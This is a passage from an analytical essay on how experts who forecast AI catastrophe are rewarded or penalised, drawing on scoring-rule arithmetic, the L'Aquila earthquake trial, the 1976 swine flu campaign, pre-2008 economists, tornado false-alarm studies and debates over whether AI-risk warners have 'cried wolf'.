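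Keynes argued that long-term investors who answer to committees, boards or banks look eccentric and rash to most people. If they succeed, people only become surer that they are rash. If they lose money in the short run, which he thought very likely, they get little mercy.

Keynes goes further than the idea of sharing the blame. He claims that a conventional failure can leave someone with a better reputation than an unconventional success. That could happen if the judges put the success down to luck, and Denrell and Fang's work on extreme forecasts suggests that they would sometimes be right. But Keynes gives no data, and his point applies to high estimates as well as low ones. In a community that expects catastrophe, someone who says 90% has failed conventionally if no catastrophe happens.

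### Four possible outcomes

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **High estimate** | Speaker: possible ridicule, less trust next time. Everyone else: the cost of any precautions, including benefits of AI that come late or never. | Speaker: credit, if anyone survives to give it. Everyone else: whatever harm the warning didn't help them avoid. |
| **Low estimate** | Speaker: no cost, perhaps some credit. Everyone else: no cost. | Speaker: blame, if anyone survives, probably shared with many others. Everyone else: the full harm. |

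When an estimate misleads people, the speaker suffers only a small part of the harm. If a warning delays a useful medicine, patients go without it, while the speaker loses some credibility. If a reassurance helps a company release a dangerous system, most of the people it harms will have had no say in the decision.

### When only survivors can grade

For a forecaster who believes q and reports p, the expected Brier score is again q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The first term is the penalty for having said too little when the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody is left to impose that penalty, and only the second term remains:

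(1 − q)p²

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts only if someone can apply it after either outcome. If no one could grade forecasts after a catastrophe, any forecaster less than certain of catastrophe would get the best expected score by reporting 0%, whether they believed the probability was 1% or 90%.

Some catastrophes would leave people to do the grading. If g is the share that would, the best report becomes

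p = gq / (gq + 1 − q)

When survivors grade forecasts with a proper scoring rule, they reward forecasters for honestly stating the probability of catastrophe given that someone survives to do the grading, rather than the overall probability they asked for.

| Forecaster's belief | Best report if every catastrophe leaves graders | If half do | If one in ten does | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
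| 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 0% |

In the forecasting tournament, the specialists' median probability was 3% for extinction by AI and 12% for an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Subtracting one median from the other is crude, but it suggests that they expected about three quarters of such disasters to leave survivors. If those survivors still graded forecasts, a specialist who believed 12% would score best by reporting about 9%, which is a much smaller distortion than reporting zero.

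Smaller accidents might also come before a catastrophe and embarrass anyone who had put the probability at zero, though how much this helps depends on how early they come. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which opposes using such estimates in government, grants that concrete evidence may come too late.

People also care about more than how their forecasts are scored. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill their family has good reason to say so, even if nobody will be around to give them credit. And a forecaster who reports a very low number may believe it. The scoring argument describes what someone who cared only about their score would do, so it is not evidence that Yann LeCun gives a low number for that reason.

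Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest a way to grade forecasters even when no one would be left to score their forecasts of catastrophe. In addition to using the usual scores, they would test how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgments, which can be checked without waiting for the outcome. But this gives forecasters a reason to study the crowd, as in the newspaper contest to which Keynes compared professional investing, where readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose.

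### Three cases with known penalties

Extinction would leave no one to punish people who gave false reassurance, but survivors of a smaller disaster can punish them. This happened in the Italian city of L'Aquila, where an earthquake killed 309 people on April 6, 2009, after months of smaller tremors. Six days earlier, an official commission had met to assess the danger. In October 2012, a court convicted six scientists and one government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

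Mackinnon (2014) introduced the L'Aquila scientists as having faced jail for failing to predict an earthquake. The charges were actually that they had failed to assess the risk adequately and had falsely reassured residents, according to the earth science magazine Eos. Prosecutors said that reassuring statements by an official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had persuaded people to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

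An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* records that Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals a year later, and Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that it upheld the remaining conviction. By then the six had been through about five years of legal proceedings and had spent two of those years convicted of manslaughter. Experts can therefore face severe consequences for a reassurance even if the courts eventually clear them.

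The 1976 swine flu campaign is the opposite case, a false alarm. Early that year, a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. David Sencer, director of the US Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended enough vaccine for the whole population. Most of his expert advisers later recalled thinking the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but they had not shared those numbers at the time.

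In the 1976 swine flu vaccination program, officials expected more blame for doing too little than for doing too much. A colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Sencer argued in his proposal that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness" (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*).

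The 1976 swine flu campaign had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but no pandemic came. About 450 of those people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, according to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*. The government stopped the vaccinations in December. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, announced that he was replacing CDC director David Sencer.

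The swine flu campaign was only part of the reason Califano removed Sencer. *Califano Comes In*, a chapter of a study of the campaign, says that Califano's team also thought Sencer had run the agency for too long and saw a good moment for a change. But the news leaked during a televised meeting where reporters watched Califano take Sencer aside, and many people concluded that Califano had fired him on the spot to distance himself from the campaign. Sencer later became New York City's health commissioner, but *Official known for '76 swine flu fiasco has died* (Stobbe, 2011), an obituary published 34 years after his removal, called his career "tainted".

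A 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic can justify precautions that will probably prove unnecessary, so the absence of a pandemic doesn't show that Sencer was wrong to prepare. His decision to vaccinate before the virus had spread is easier to criticize. One adviser had wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead, which would have spared the Guillain-Barré patients. In 2006 Sencer and Millar, who had also worked on the campaign, conceded that the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate, but they still defended it and argued that it is better to overreact than to do too little when lives are at stake.

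Economists who gave reassurance before the 2008 financial crisis mostly went unpunished. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, held partly to celebrate Alan Greenspan's years as head of the US Federal Reserve. Rajan asked whether financial development had made the world riskier, and argued that the way financial firms paid people encouraged them to risk rare but severe losses.

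Rajan had told his wife that the speech would "either make or break me", he recalled in an interview with Walker, *Raghuram Rajan — Debt, Monetary Policy, and Unintended Consequences*. He knew he would look stupid if nothing happened. Greenspan was visibly displeased, and the economist Larry Summers called the argument's premise "slightly Luddite". In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which relied heavily on private interest and technological change to keep finance healthy.

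The critics' careers didn't suffer much. Donald Kohn became vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2006 and kept the job through the crisis, and Summers became a senior White House adviser in 2009. The IMF had ignored its own chief economist's warning, as Baker (2011) pointed out. That year the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed the IMF's failure partly on groupthink and a culture that discouraged contrarian views. Senior staff had told the evaluators that strong dissent could ruin a career, and they saw that nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. This is good evidence for the first half of Keynes's remark.

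Rajan is evidence against the second half, since he succeeded unconventionally and went on to run India's central bank. But he already had a senior post when he spoke, and he gave no date that critics could hold him to. He is also famous because he was right. Rajan told Walker that at any time there might be 15 people warning of disaster, and one of them will almost always be right. The reputations of the other 14 would be a better test, but nobody has followed them up.

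Less senior people may have suffered more for giving warnings. Rajan recalled asking a risk manager at a European bank in 2007 why no risk managers at a meeting were talking about risk. The man answered that anyone who had talked about it was no longer there. The story is secondhand and the people in it are unnamed, but it fits what IMF staff said about dissent.

### What decides the blame

| Who was wrong | Who shared the error | Could people identify victims? | Speaker's position | Penalty |
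|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six L'Aquila scientists | The rest of the commission | Yes, 29 in the charges | Expert advisers | Convictions, later overturned |
| De Bernardinis | The rest of the commission | Yes, 13 in the final conviction | Senior official who spoke to the public | Two-year suspended sentence |
| Sencer | His advisers, the president and Congress | Yes, about 450 patients | Head of a government agency | Lost his post |
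| Economists before 2008 | Much of the profession | Not for any one forecast | Mostly academics and officials | Little |

The L'Aquila case is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because all seven defendants were charged over the same meeting and the same deaths. Only De Bernardinis, the official who had made the public statements, still stood convicted after the appeal, a distinction that an observer quoted in Physics World thought appropriate. But the appeal court cleared even him over 16 of the 29 deaths, and nobody outside the court knew why when it gave its verdict, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*.

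Being wrong along with many others protected the economists better than it protected Sencer. His plan had wide support, but he ran the agency that proposed it, and a new government could replace him more easily than it could punish a committee. The financial crisis harmed far more people than the vaccine did, but a family that lost its home couldn't trace the loss to a particular economist's forecast. The Guillain-Barré patients could point to an injection, although some of them would have fallen ill without it.

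These are only a few cases, and they are well known partly because people were penalized. If they are a guide, people who survive an AI disaster will mostly blame the executives and officials who approved the system and said it was safe. A researcher who had given the same 5% estimate as everyone else would probably escape blame. After a needless slowdown, people would again blame officials, but they might do so less harshly, because nobody can name the patients whom an AI-designed drug would have saved.

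### Advice that hides whether it was right

In all three cases, people eventually learned what had happened. Sometimes an expert's advice determines whether anyone finds out. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) gives the example of Sarah, who advises Jamal not to invest in Rajeev's start-up. If the start-up gets no money, Jamal will never find out whether it would have succeeded, or whether Sarah was right.

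Their model is a version of reputational cheap talk in which the audience learns more about the outcome when the expert's advice makes it more optimistic. In the simplest case, people invest if their confidence passes some threshold, and they see the result only if they invest.

Suppose a start-up has a 40% chance of being good. As in the earlier worked example, half of all experts are able and always right, half are coin-flippers, and the audience expects honesty. An expert who gets a favorable signal now thinks the start-up has a 67% chance of being good. These are the expert's expected reputations:

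| Advice after a favorable signal | If the outcome always becomes known | If it becomes known only after investment |
|---|---|---|
| "Invest" (honest) | 44% | 44% |
| "Don't invest" | 22% | 55% |

The expert does better by being honest when the outcome always becomes known, but by rejecting a start-up that is probably good when a "no" keeps the outcome hidden. In general, these experts can give honest advice at priors from 25% to 75% if the outcome always becomes known, but only from 50% to 75% if a "no" hides it. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry because it works against unfamiliar products that people already doubt. Film critics and academic referees can have the same incentive.

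A better reputation can make the problem worse, which Camara and Dupuis call the guru effect. Suppose investors think a start-up has a 40% chance of being good, and will fund it if that chance is at least 25%. If an expert who is right 65% of the time says "no", the investors' estimate falls to 26%, and they still invest. If an expert who is right 75% of the time says "no", it falls to 18%, and they don't invest, so nobody learns whether the start-up was good. Only the more respected expert is therefore tempted to say "no" to hide the outcome.

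If a company shelves an AI system because an adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 60%, nobody will learn whether the system was dangerous. If the company builds it with more safeguards and no catastrophe follows, that outcome can't show whether the safeguards were necessary. Releasing a system normally shows whether it was dangerous, although any people it kills won't find out. Testing a system in a closed environment, or releasing it to a few users first, would give some evidence about both false alarms and false reassurances.

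Advice to stop building AI prevents people from finding out whether the adviser was right only if they follow it, and companies have kept building AI despite Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings. Giving a high estimate therefore doesn't imply that someone is trying to avoid being judged on it, and most people who give one may not be. An adviser inside a company who can block a release is in a better position to avoid being proved wrong.

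The adviser's best choice also depends on the audience's prior. If the audience thinks a system has a 60% chance of being catastrophic, the numbers are the same as for the start-up, and an adviser with a reassuring signal does better to say "don't build it". If the audience starts at 10%, as in the earlier example, an adviser with an alarming signal still does better to say the system is safe. Hiding the outcome doesn't help this adviser, because the audience already thinks less of people who raise alarms.

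A second expert can help when a single "no" would otherwise hide the outcome, because the other expert may say "yes" and reveal it. But if it takes two rejections to hide the outcome, adding a second expert makes honesty harder. Rival AI companies could act like a helpful second expert. If one company shelves a system and another releases something similar, people will learn something about whether the first company's adviser was right, which they wouldn't if every company stopped.

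## False alarms and disbelieved warnings

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy keeps shouting that a wolf has come when there is none. The farmers run to help each time, until a real wolf appears and nobody believes him. People now use "crying wolf" for any loss of credibility through earlier false alarms, whether or not the speaker meant to deceive. A Cassandra is someone whose warning is correct but not believed. In Greek myth, Apollo gave Cassandra the power to see the future and then cursed her so that nobody would listen.

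The farmers disbelieve the boy who cried wolf because of his record, so he could have kept his credibility by shouting less often. Cassandra had no bad record, so her listeners must have disbelieved her for some other reason, and more careful forecasting wouldn't have helped her. Raghuram Rajan was closer to Cassandra in 2005, since his critics at Jackson Hole attacked his premise, not his past forecasts.

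### Why good warnings usually come to nothing

A precaution is worth taking if its cost C is less than the loss L it would avert, multiplied by the probability p of that loss:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

If a precaution costs one fiftieth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 2%. At 2%, an average of 49 in 50 warnings will be followed by no disaster. Someone who issues ten separate warnings at that probability, all correctly judged, has an 82% chance of seeing no disaster.

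The blog worldspiritsockpuppet uses the fable of the boy who cried wolf to argue that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip up the hill, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. The blogger suspects that people who see real dangers in AI keep quiet because they assume they will get only one chance to raise an alarm.

The formula can be used to justify warning that a danger is unlikely but worth guarding against, but not wrongly predicting that disaster is nearly certain. The threshold also depends on how likely the precaution is to work. If a slowdown in AI development had only an even chance of preventing the catastrophe, it would avert half as much loss on average, and the threshold would double to 4%.

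False alarms can also make people less responsive to later warnings. If the expected harm from this equals the cost of one precaution for each false alarm, the threshold for warning rises from 2% to about 3.9%. How much a warner should hold back therefore depends on how much trust a false alarm destroys.

### What false alarms do to trust

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory for *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with electric shocks, called off the threat and then repeated it, and they showed less fear the second time. But people can be less afraid and still take shelter, so later researchers studied behavior.

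Much of the evidence comes from tornadoes, because about three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, after adjusting for factors such as tornado strength. However, they had no data on whether anyone ignored a warning.

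Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 residents of counties that had been under a tornado warning, within a month of each event. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower for each ten-percentage-point increase in the county's false-alarm ratio. But residents didn't seem to know the ratio. Almost two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and those ratings predicted neither the real ratio nor what people did. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about their result, which is sensible because residents appeared to be responding to a ratio they hadn't noticed.

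Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry wolf effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual average in their counties was about 87%. The actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they had taken shelter or gathered supplies. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report having acted, perhaps because people who take shelter remember the times when nothing happened. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to follow the next warning, though 44% expected to be more critical of it.

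The results of the two surveys differ by more than their margins of error would easily explain. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent storm, while Lim and colleagues asked people to recall older ones, so the Trainor survey probably measured behavior better. But most of the hurricane and flood research that Trainor and colleagues reviewed had found no crying-wolf effect. The effect probably exists in some places and is smaller than forecasters fear.

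Experiments can isolate the cause more cleanly. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide on 60 simulated winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid gave advice, but the experimenters varied how cautious it was. Some students also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full results for 354 participants:

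| Aid advises salting from | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Trust out of 6, without and with probabilities | Expected cost per night, without and with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.3, 2.4 | $1,084, $1,028 |
| 20% (optimal) | 64% | 2.4, 2.8 | $1,050, $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.7, 2.8 | $1,033, $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.6, 2.9 | $1,042, $997 |

Even the best possible advice was a false alarm 64% of the time. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or costs. Adding the probability to the optimal advice closed about 45% of the gap between what students spent and the least they could have spent. Students who got the most cautious advice without probabilities did no better than students who got no advice. Salting every night would have cost $1,000, less than any group without probabilities spent, so second-guessing the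 warnings cost more than obeying them all would have.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a larger benefit from stating probabilities. Their participants played 100 rounds in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. In one version the precaution was expensive, and people who knew only the average risk usually gambled. When the risk in a round was high enough to justify paying, 88% paid if they saw the probability, but only 62% did if they saw just the advice to pay. Each wrong forecast also made people less likely to follow later forecasts that called for a change of habit. It lowered the odds by about 5% when they saw probabilities and by about 9% when they saw only advice. Explaining how the advice was calculated was no substitute for stating the probability.

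Stating a probability can also make people less likely to act. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, people who saw that figure salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. They apparently took a one-in-five chance as a reason not to salt. Most public estimates of AI catastrophe are lower than that, so an expert who says 5% may preserve more trust but persuade fewer people to act than one who says "disaster is coming".

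LeClerc suggested comparing a rare danger with its usual level. For example, a smoker's 1.25% chance of lung cancer may sound small, but it is almost six times a nonsmoker's. This method is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because nobody knows of a usual level to compare it with.

### From tornadoes to a single catastrophe

These results carry over only partly to AI. The students got feedback 60 or 100 times in an hour on whether they were right. Tornado warnings are often wrong, but each real tornado reminds people why the warnings exist. A warning of extinction can never regain credibility that way. The precautions also differ, since a family can go to the basement without asking anyone, while slowing AI development would require action by governments and companies and would burden people who don't believe in the danger.

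Tornado warnings come from a single source, so the public has one record to judge. Hundreds of people warn about AI, with different forecasts and reasons, and critics can count one person's false alarm against all of them.

People judge a false alarm by how it came about, and this may carry over to warnings about AI. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises warning agencies that a single false alarm usually does no lasting damage if people understand why it happened, though repeated ones can. A warning siren in Carnation, Washington, has repeatedly gone off by mistake, and one resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would wait and try to find out whether it was real. A forecaster can explain why a storm looked dangerous and then turned, but the only explanation for a faulty siren is that it is broken.

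But explanations don't always help. In June 2026, officials evacuated hundreds of people from the coast of Wellington, New Zealand, before a storm swell whose largest waves reached about 10 meters. The damage was limited, and people asked whether the warning had been an overreaction. Two months earlier, during a cyclone warning, a local mayor had refused to declare an emergency and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, think such reactions come less from fatigue with warnings than from distrust of institutions. A better forecasting record won't persuade someone who rejects a cyclone warning because of the politics of whoever issued it.

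### How to recognize a Cassandra

Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief who warned about al-Qaeda before the September 2001 attacks, and R. P. Eddy tried to work out how to recognize Cassandras in advance. The first half of their book *Warnings* (2017) describes experts who foresaw disasters, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, but failed to persuade the people in charge. Clarke and Eddy grouped the features these cases had in common under four headings: the warning, the decision-makers who hear it, the person who gives it, and the critics.

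The warnings in their cases typically concerned something that had never happened before, or sounded outlandish. Often no decision-maker was clearly responsible for acting on them. The person giving the warning was usually a proven technical expert who reasoned from data and felt personally responsible for getting people to listen. Some of these experts were hard to like. Critics often had careers or money invested in the accepted view, or wanted more certainty than the evidence allowed.

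The second half of *Warnings* applies these criteria to dangers that were still open questions, and its chapter on AI presents Eliezer Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra. He fits some of the criteria well, since nobody has seen an AI takeover, many people find the idea absurd, and many of his critics work in the AI industry. He fits less well as a proven technical expert who reasons from data, because he is self-taught and argues mainly from theory. Geoffrey Hinton, who was not yet warning publicly about extinction in 2017, has the expertise, but he also has a Nobel Prize and constant press coverage, so he is hardly ignored.

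Clarke and Eddy drew their criteria from a biased sample. They started from disasters that happened and looked for people who had predicted them. People who gave equally strange warnings and were wrong are mostly forgotten, so nobody knows how many of them met the same criteria. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. His warning was unprecedented and outlandish, and physicists with careers invested in the project correctly rejected it.

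Suppose that 2% of disbelieved warnings are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones come from proven experts. If 80% of the wrong ones also come from proven experts, expertise doesn't help identify the correct ones. If only 40% do, an expert's disbelieved warning has a 3.9% chance of being correct. The expert is still very likely to be wrong, but that chance would justify a precaution costing one fiftieth of the loss.

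Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst and one of the book's Cassandras, became famous for warning in 2007 that Citigroup was in trouble. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizable defaults by American cities and states, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but they didn't happen. Whitney may have been a good analyst who was wrong once, but anyone who acted on her second warning because the first was right would have lost money.

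A fairer method is to collect warnings before asking which were right. The sociologist Allan Mazur did this with 31 true and false health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from the pesticide DDT to fluoride in drinking water. He looked for features visible at the start that best separated the true warnings from the false ones, such as where a warning came from, how biased its main backers were and how the media covered it. The sample is small, and all the warnings concerned harms that would leave people alive to study them.

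People who give correct reassurance and are ignored are even easier to forget. The adviser who wanted to stockpile the swine flu vaccine in 1976 turned out to be right, but there is no name from myth, like "Cassandra", for people like him.

### Whether AI's critics have cried wolf

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argued in 2026 that people who keep announcing that AGI is imminent have damaged their own cause. He thinks their overselling may lead people to ignore the warnings once real AGI comes. He wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and thinks that even 10 to 20 years would not be long.

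But Marcus spends most of his essay on the opposite problem. He complains that investors and the US government believed the talk of world-changing AI, which made the companies rich and officials determined to control the technology. That would be a harm of exaggeration, but not of crying wolf, because they were still listening. He also mainly disputes predictions of when AGI will arrive, not the probability of catastrophe. In a 2025 draft that he quotes, he said it "beggars belief" that all the weaknesses of language models would be solved within 24 to 36 months. That period ends in 2027 or 2028, and AI has improved a great deal since he wrote the draft, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

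In 2023, just after leading scientists and executives began signing public warnings, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who shares the concern about extinction, worried about a backlash. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, people in 2028 would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly to them. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed just as the real danger was approaching. He advised people giving warnings to say plainly that the danger might be decades off and that they didn't know when it would come.

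One reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument. Another reader expected impressive products to have the opposite effect, because people who benefit from a technology and see no disaster will conclude that it is safe. By late 2026 the first reader seemed closer to right, since Jacob Coxon's warning had reached a far larger audience than Jan Leike's had two years earlier. But AI had advanced quickly, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was describing what would happen if it didn't.

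The journalist Kevin Roose said in December 2024 that AI safety advocates already had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. One such advocate then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and got none. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic, so the search wasn't thorough. But Roose and the other critics the advocate checked hadn't cited any failed predictions either.

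The replies did identify other kinds of overstatement. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, classed models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations as a potential existential risk if seriously misaligned, although companies had already released models trained with more. The report was proposing rules rather than predicting a disaster, and by the cost-loss formula a rule can be sensible even if the disaster is unlikely. But a threshold that covers models already in harmless daily use makes the next threshold harder to defend.

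The search also found few warnings that anyone could have proved wrong. Yudkowsky has generally declined to say when AI will become lethal, so he has no deadline to miss. The advocate, to their credit, offered one, saying it would be fair to say that the movement had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hadn't appeared within ten years at most. That deadline falls in about 2035, but it doesn't settle how much credibility the movement should lose for each uneventful year before then.

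The example critics use most often is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company released only a small version and withheld the full one, citing concerns about malicious uses such as fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. It didn't warn of extinction or of the model escaping human control, and it said it wasn't sure that withholding the model was the right decision. Headlines nevertheless called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

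OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Withholding a model can prevent people from learning whether it was dangerous. This case had a partial test, because two young computer scientists had released a comparable model in August, and no wave of fake news followed.

OpenAI did not warn that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe, so GPT-2 was not a false alarm about catastrophe. OpenAI's warning about misuse was early, since criminals did later use language models for phishing and spam, but mostly better models than GPT-2. The precaution also did little harm, because researchers waited nine months for the full version of a model whose text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. Even a small chance of serious misuse would have justified that delay. Because the public remembered the headline,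 the decision still damaged the reputations of OpenAI and of people who had nothing to do with it.

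## Whether years without an AI catastrophe discredit earlier warnings

By late 2026, four years had passed since the release of ChatGPT, and no AI catastrophe had happened. Many critics count this against the people who warned of one. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. The people who gave warnings predicted an AI catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe has not come.
3. A failed prediction lowers the credibility of whoever made it.
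4. So these people deserve less credibility than they had before.

### Where the argument is weak

The first premise is often false. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe is predicting that there probably won't be one. Many of the best-known estimates have deadlines that are still years away, such as Evan Hubinger's in 2036. The advocate who asked on Twitter for failed predictions of AI catastrophe got none.

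Critics can reply that the public rarely hears careful estimates such as a 10% chance of catastrophe. Wennerberg notes that the activist group Stop AI puts "AI WILL KILL US ALL" on its posters, which anyone would read as a claim of certainty. That criticism is fair when applied to Stop AI, but not to a researcher who gave a probability. Even the poster's prediction has no date, so the years without a catastrophe can't have disproved it.

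Some dated predictions have failed, mostly ones about what AI would be able to do. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, put the real share at about 40% once that time was up. He concluded that people should put less weight on Anthropic's forecasts, mainly those about how quickly the world will adopt AI. That seems about right, since someone who was too early about coding may also be too early about dangerous AI, but the mistake has little bearing on how dangerous such AI would be.

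The second premise, that the catastrophe has not come, is true, but it holds both for warnings whose deadline has passed and for those whose deadline hasn't. Mowshowitz compares the critics to someone who says in 1911 that a 1906 warning of war was a fever dream, or who says in February 2020 that Covid was a false alarm because nobody they know has it. These comparisons show that a correct warning can look wrong for a while. But Mowshowitz chose two warnings that came true, and a critic could as easily choose two that never did.

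The third premise is right if each person loses credibility only for their own predictions, and in proportion to how confident those predictions were. People who talk about "the doomers" as a group tend to ignore both conditions.

### What a quiet period should cost

Bayes' rule shows how large the reputational penalty should be. Suppose an observer initially thinks a forecaster who warned of catastrophe is as likely to be right as one who said the chance was almost zero.

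A forecaster who said there was a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, with the risk spread evenly, implied a 96% chance of four years without a catastrophe. The other forecaster put that chance at almost 100%. The observer's confidence in the first forecaster should therefore fall from 50% to 0.96/(0.96 + 1), or about 49%.

| What the forecaster said | What happened | Probability the forecaster gave to that | Observer's confidence, starting from 50% |
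|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years, spread evenly | Four quiet years | 96% | 49% |
| 20% within a year | A quiet year | 80% | 44% |
| 90% by a certain date | The date passed quietly | 10% | 9% |
| 90% if anyone builds superintelligence | Nobody has built it | Same as the other forecaster | 50% |

In the last row, neither forecaster expected superintelligence to cause a catastrophe before it existed, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't favor either of them. But if one of them also predicted that someone would build superintelligence by 2025, that separate prediction failed.

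The forecaster who said almost zero gains equally little. After four years without a catastrophe, the probability that this forecaster is right has risen only from 50% to 51%.

Small penalties add up if someone keeps making the same forecast. A reader might start with 50% confidence in a forecaster's estimate and otherwise believe there is no risk. If the forecaster says "20% within a year" every year, the reader's confidence in the estimate should fall to about 25% after five years without a catastrophe and 10% after ten. If the forecaster instead keeps saying "10% within ten years", it would still be about 45% after twenty.

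The penalty should therefore depend on what the person said, especially the date, the condition and the confidence. Buck Shlegeris's "maybe 20%" within a year has a clear date and moderate confidence. Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" has a date but only a minimum confidence. Four quiet years would lower an observer's confidence to 49% if Hubinger meant 10%, and to 44% if he meant 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim about superintelligence is extremely confident, but it has a condition and no date, so quiet years without such AI don't count against it.

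It is best to ask the speaker for any missing detail before the outcome is known. A speaker who won't give a date can't lose credibility when a date passes, but shouldn't later get credit for good timing.

### When most of the risk comes later

Few people who warn about AI think the risk is the same every year. They mostly fear systems much more capable than today's, so they expect the early years to be safer. Suppose a forecaster says "10% within ten years" but thinks the risk rises steadily, making the tenth year ten times as dangerous as the first. The first four years then account for only 1.8 of the ten percentage points. If they pass without a catastrophe, an observer's confidence in the forecast should drop only from 50% to 49.5%. If the forecaster places all the risk in the last five years, that confidence shouldn't drop at all.

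This defense works only for people who said beforehand that the risk would come late. Otherwise anyone could escape a penalty by changing their prediction to a few years later.

Forecasters who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years should lower that estimate as years pass without one. If the risk was spread evenly over the decade, the chance of catastrophe in the last six years is about 6% once the first four have passed safely. If the risk was rising steadily, it is about 8%. Someone who still says 10% by the original date needs some new reason for worry. Someone who now says 10% "within the next ten years" is making a new forecast with a later end date.

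### What survivors can learn from surviving

When the predicted catastrophe is extinction, some people would reject even these small penalties, because nobody could have lived to see the warning come true. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, makes a similar argument about natural disasters. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that we could never find evidence of, because they would have prevented us from existing.

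If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given million years, and intelligent life survived only 10% of eruptions, then on average 500 planets would have no eruption and intelligent life would survive on 50 of the other 500. Only 50 (9%) of the 550 planets that still had intelligent life would have had an eruption, although the real chance was 50%. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that survivors systematically underestimate such dangers, and that they should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

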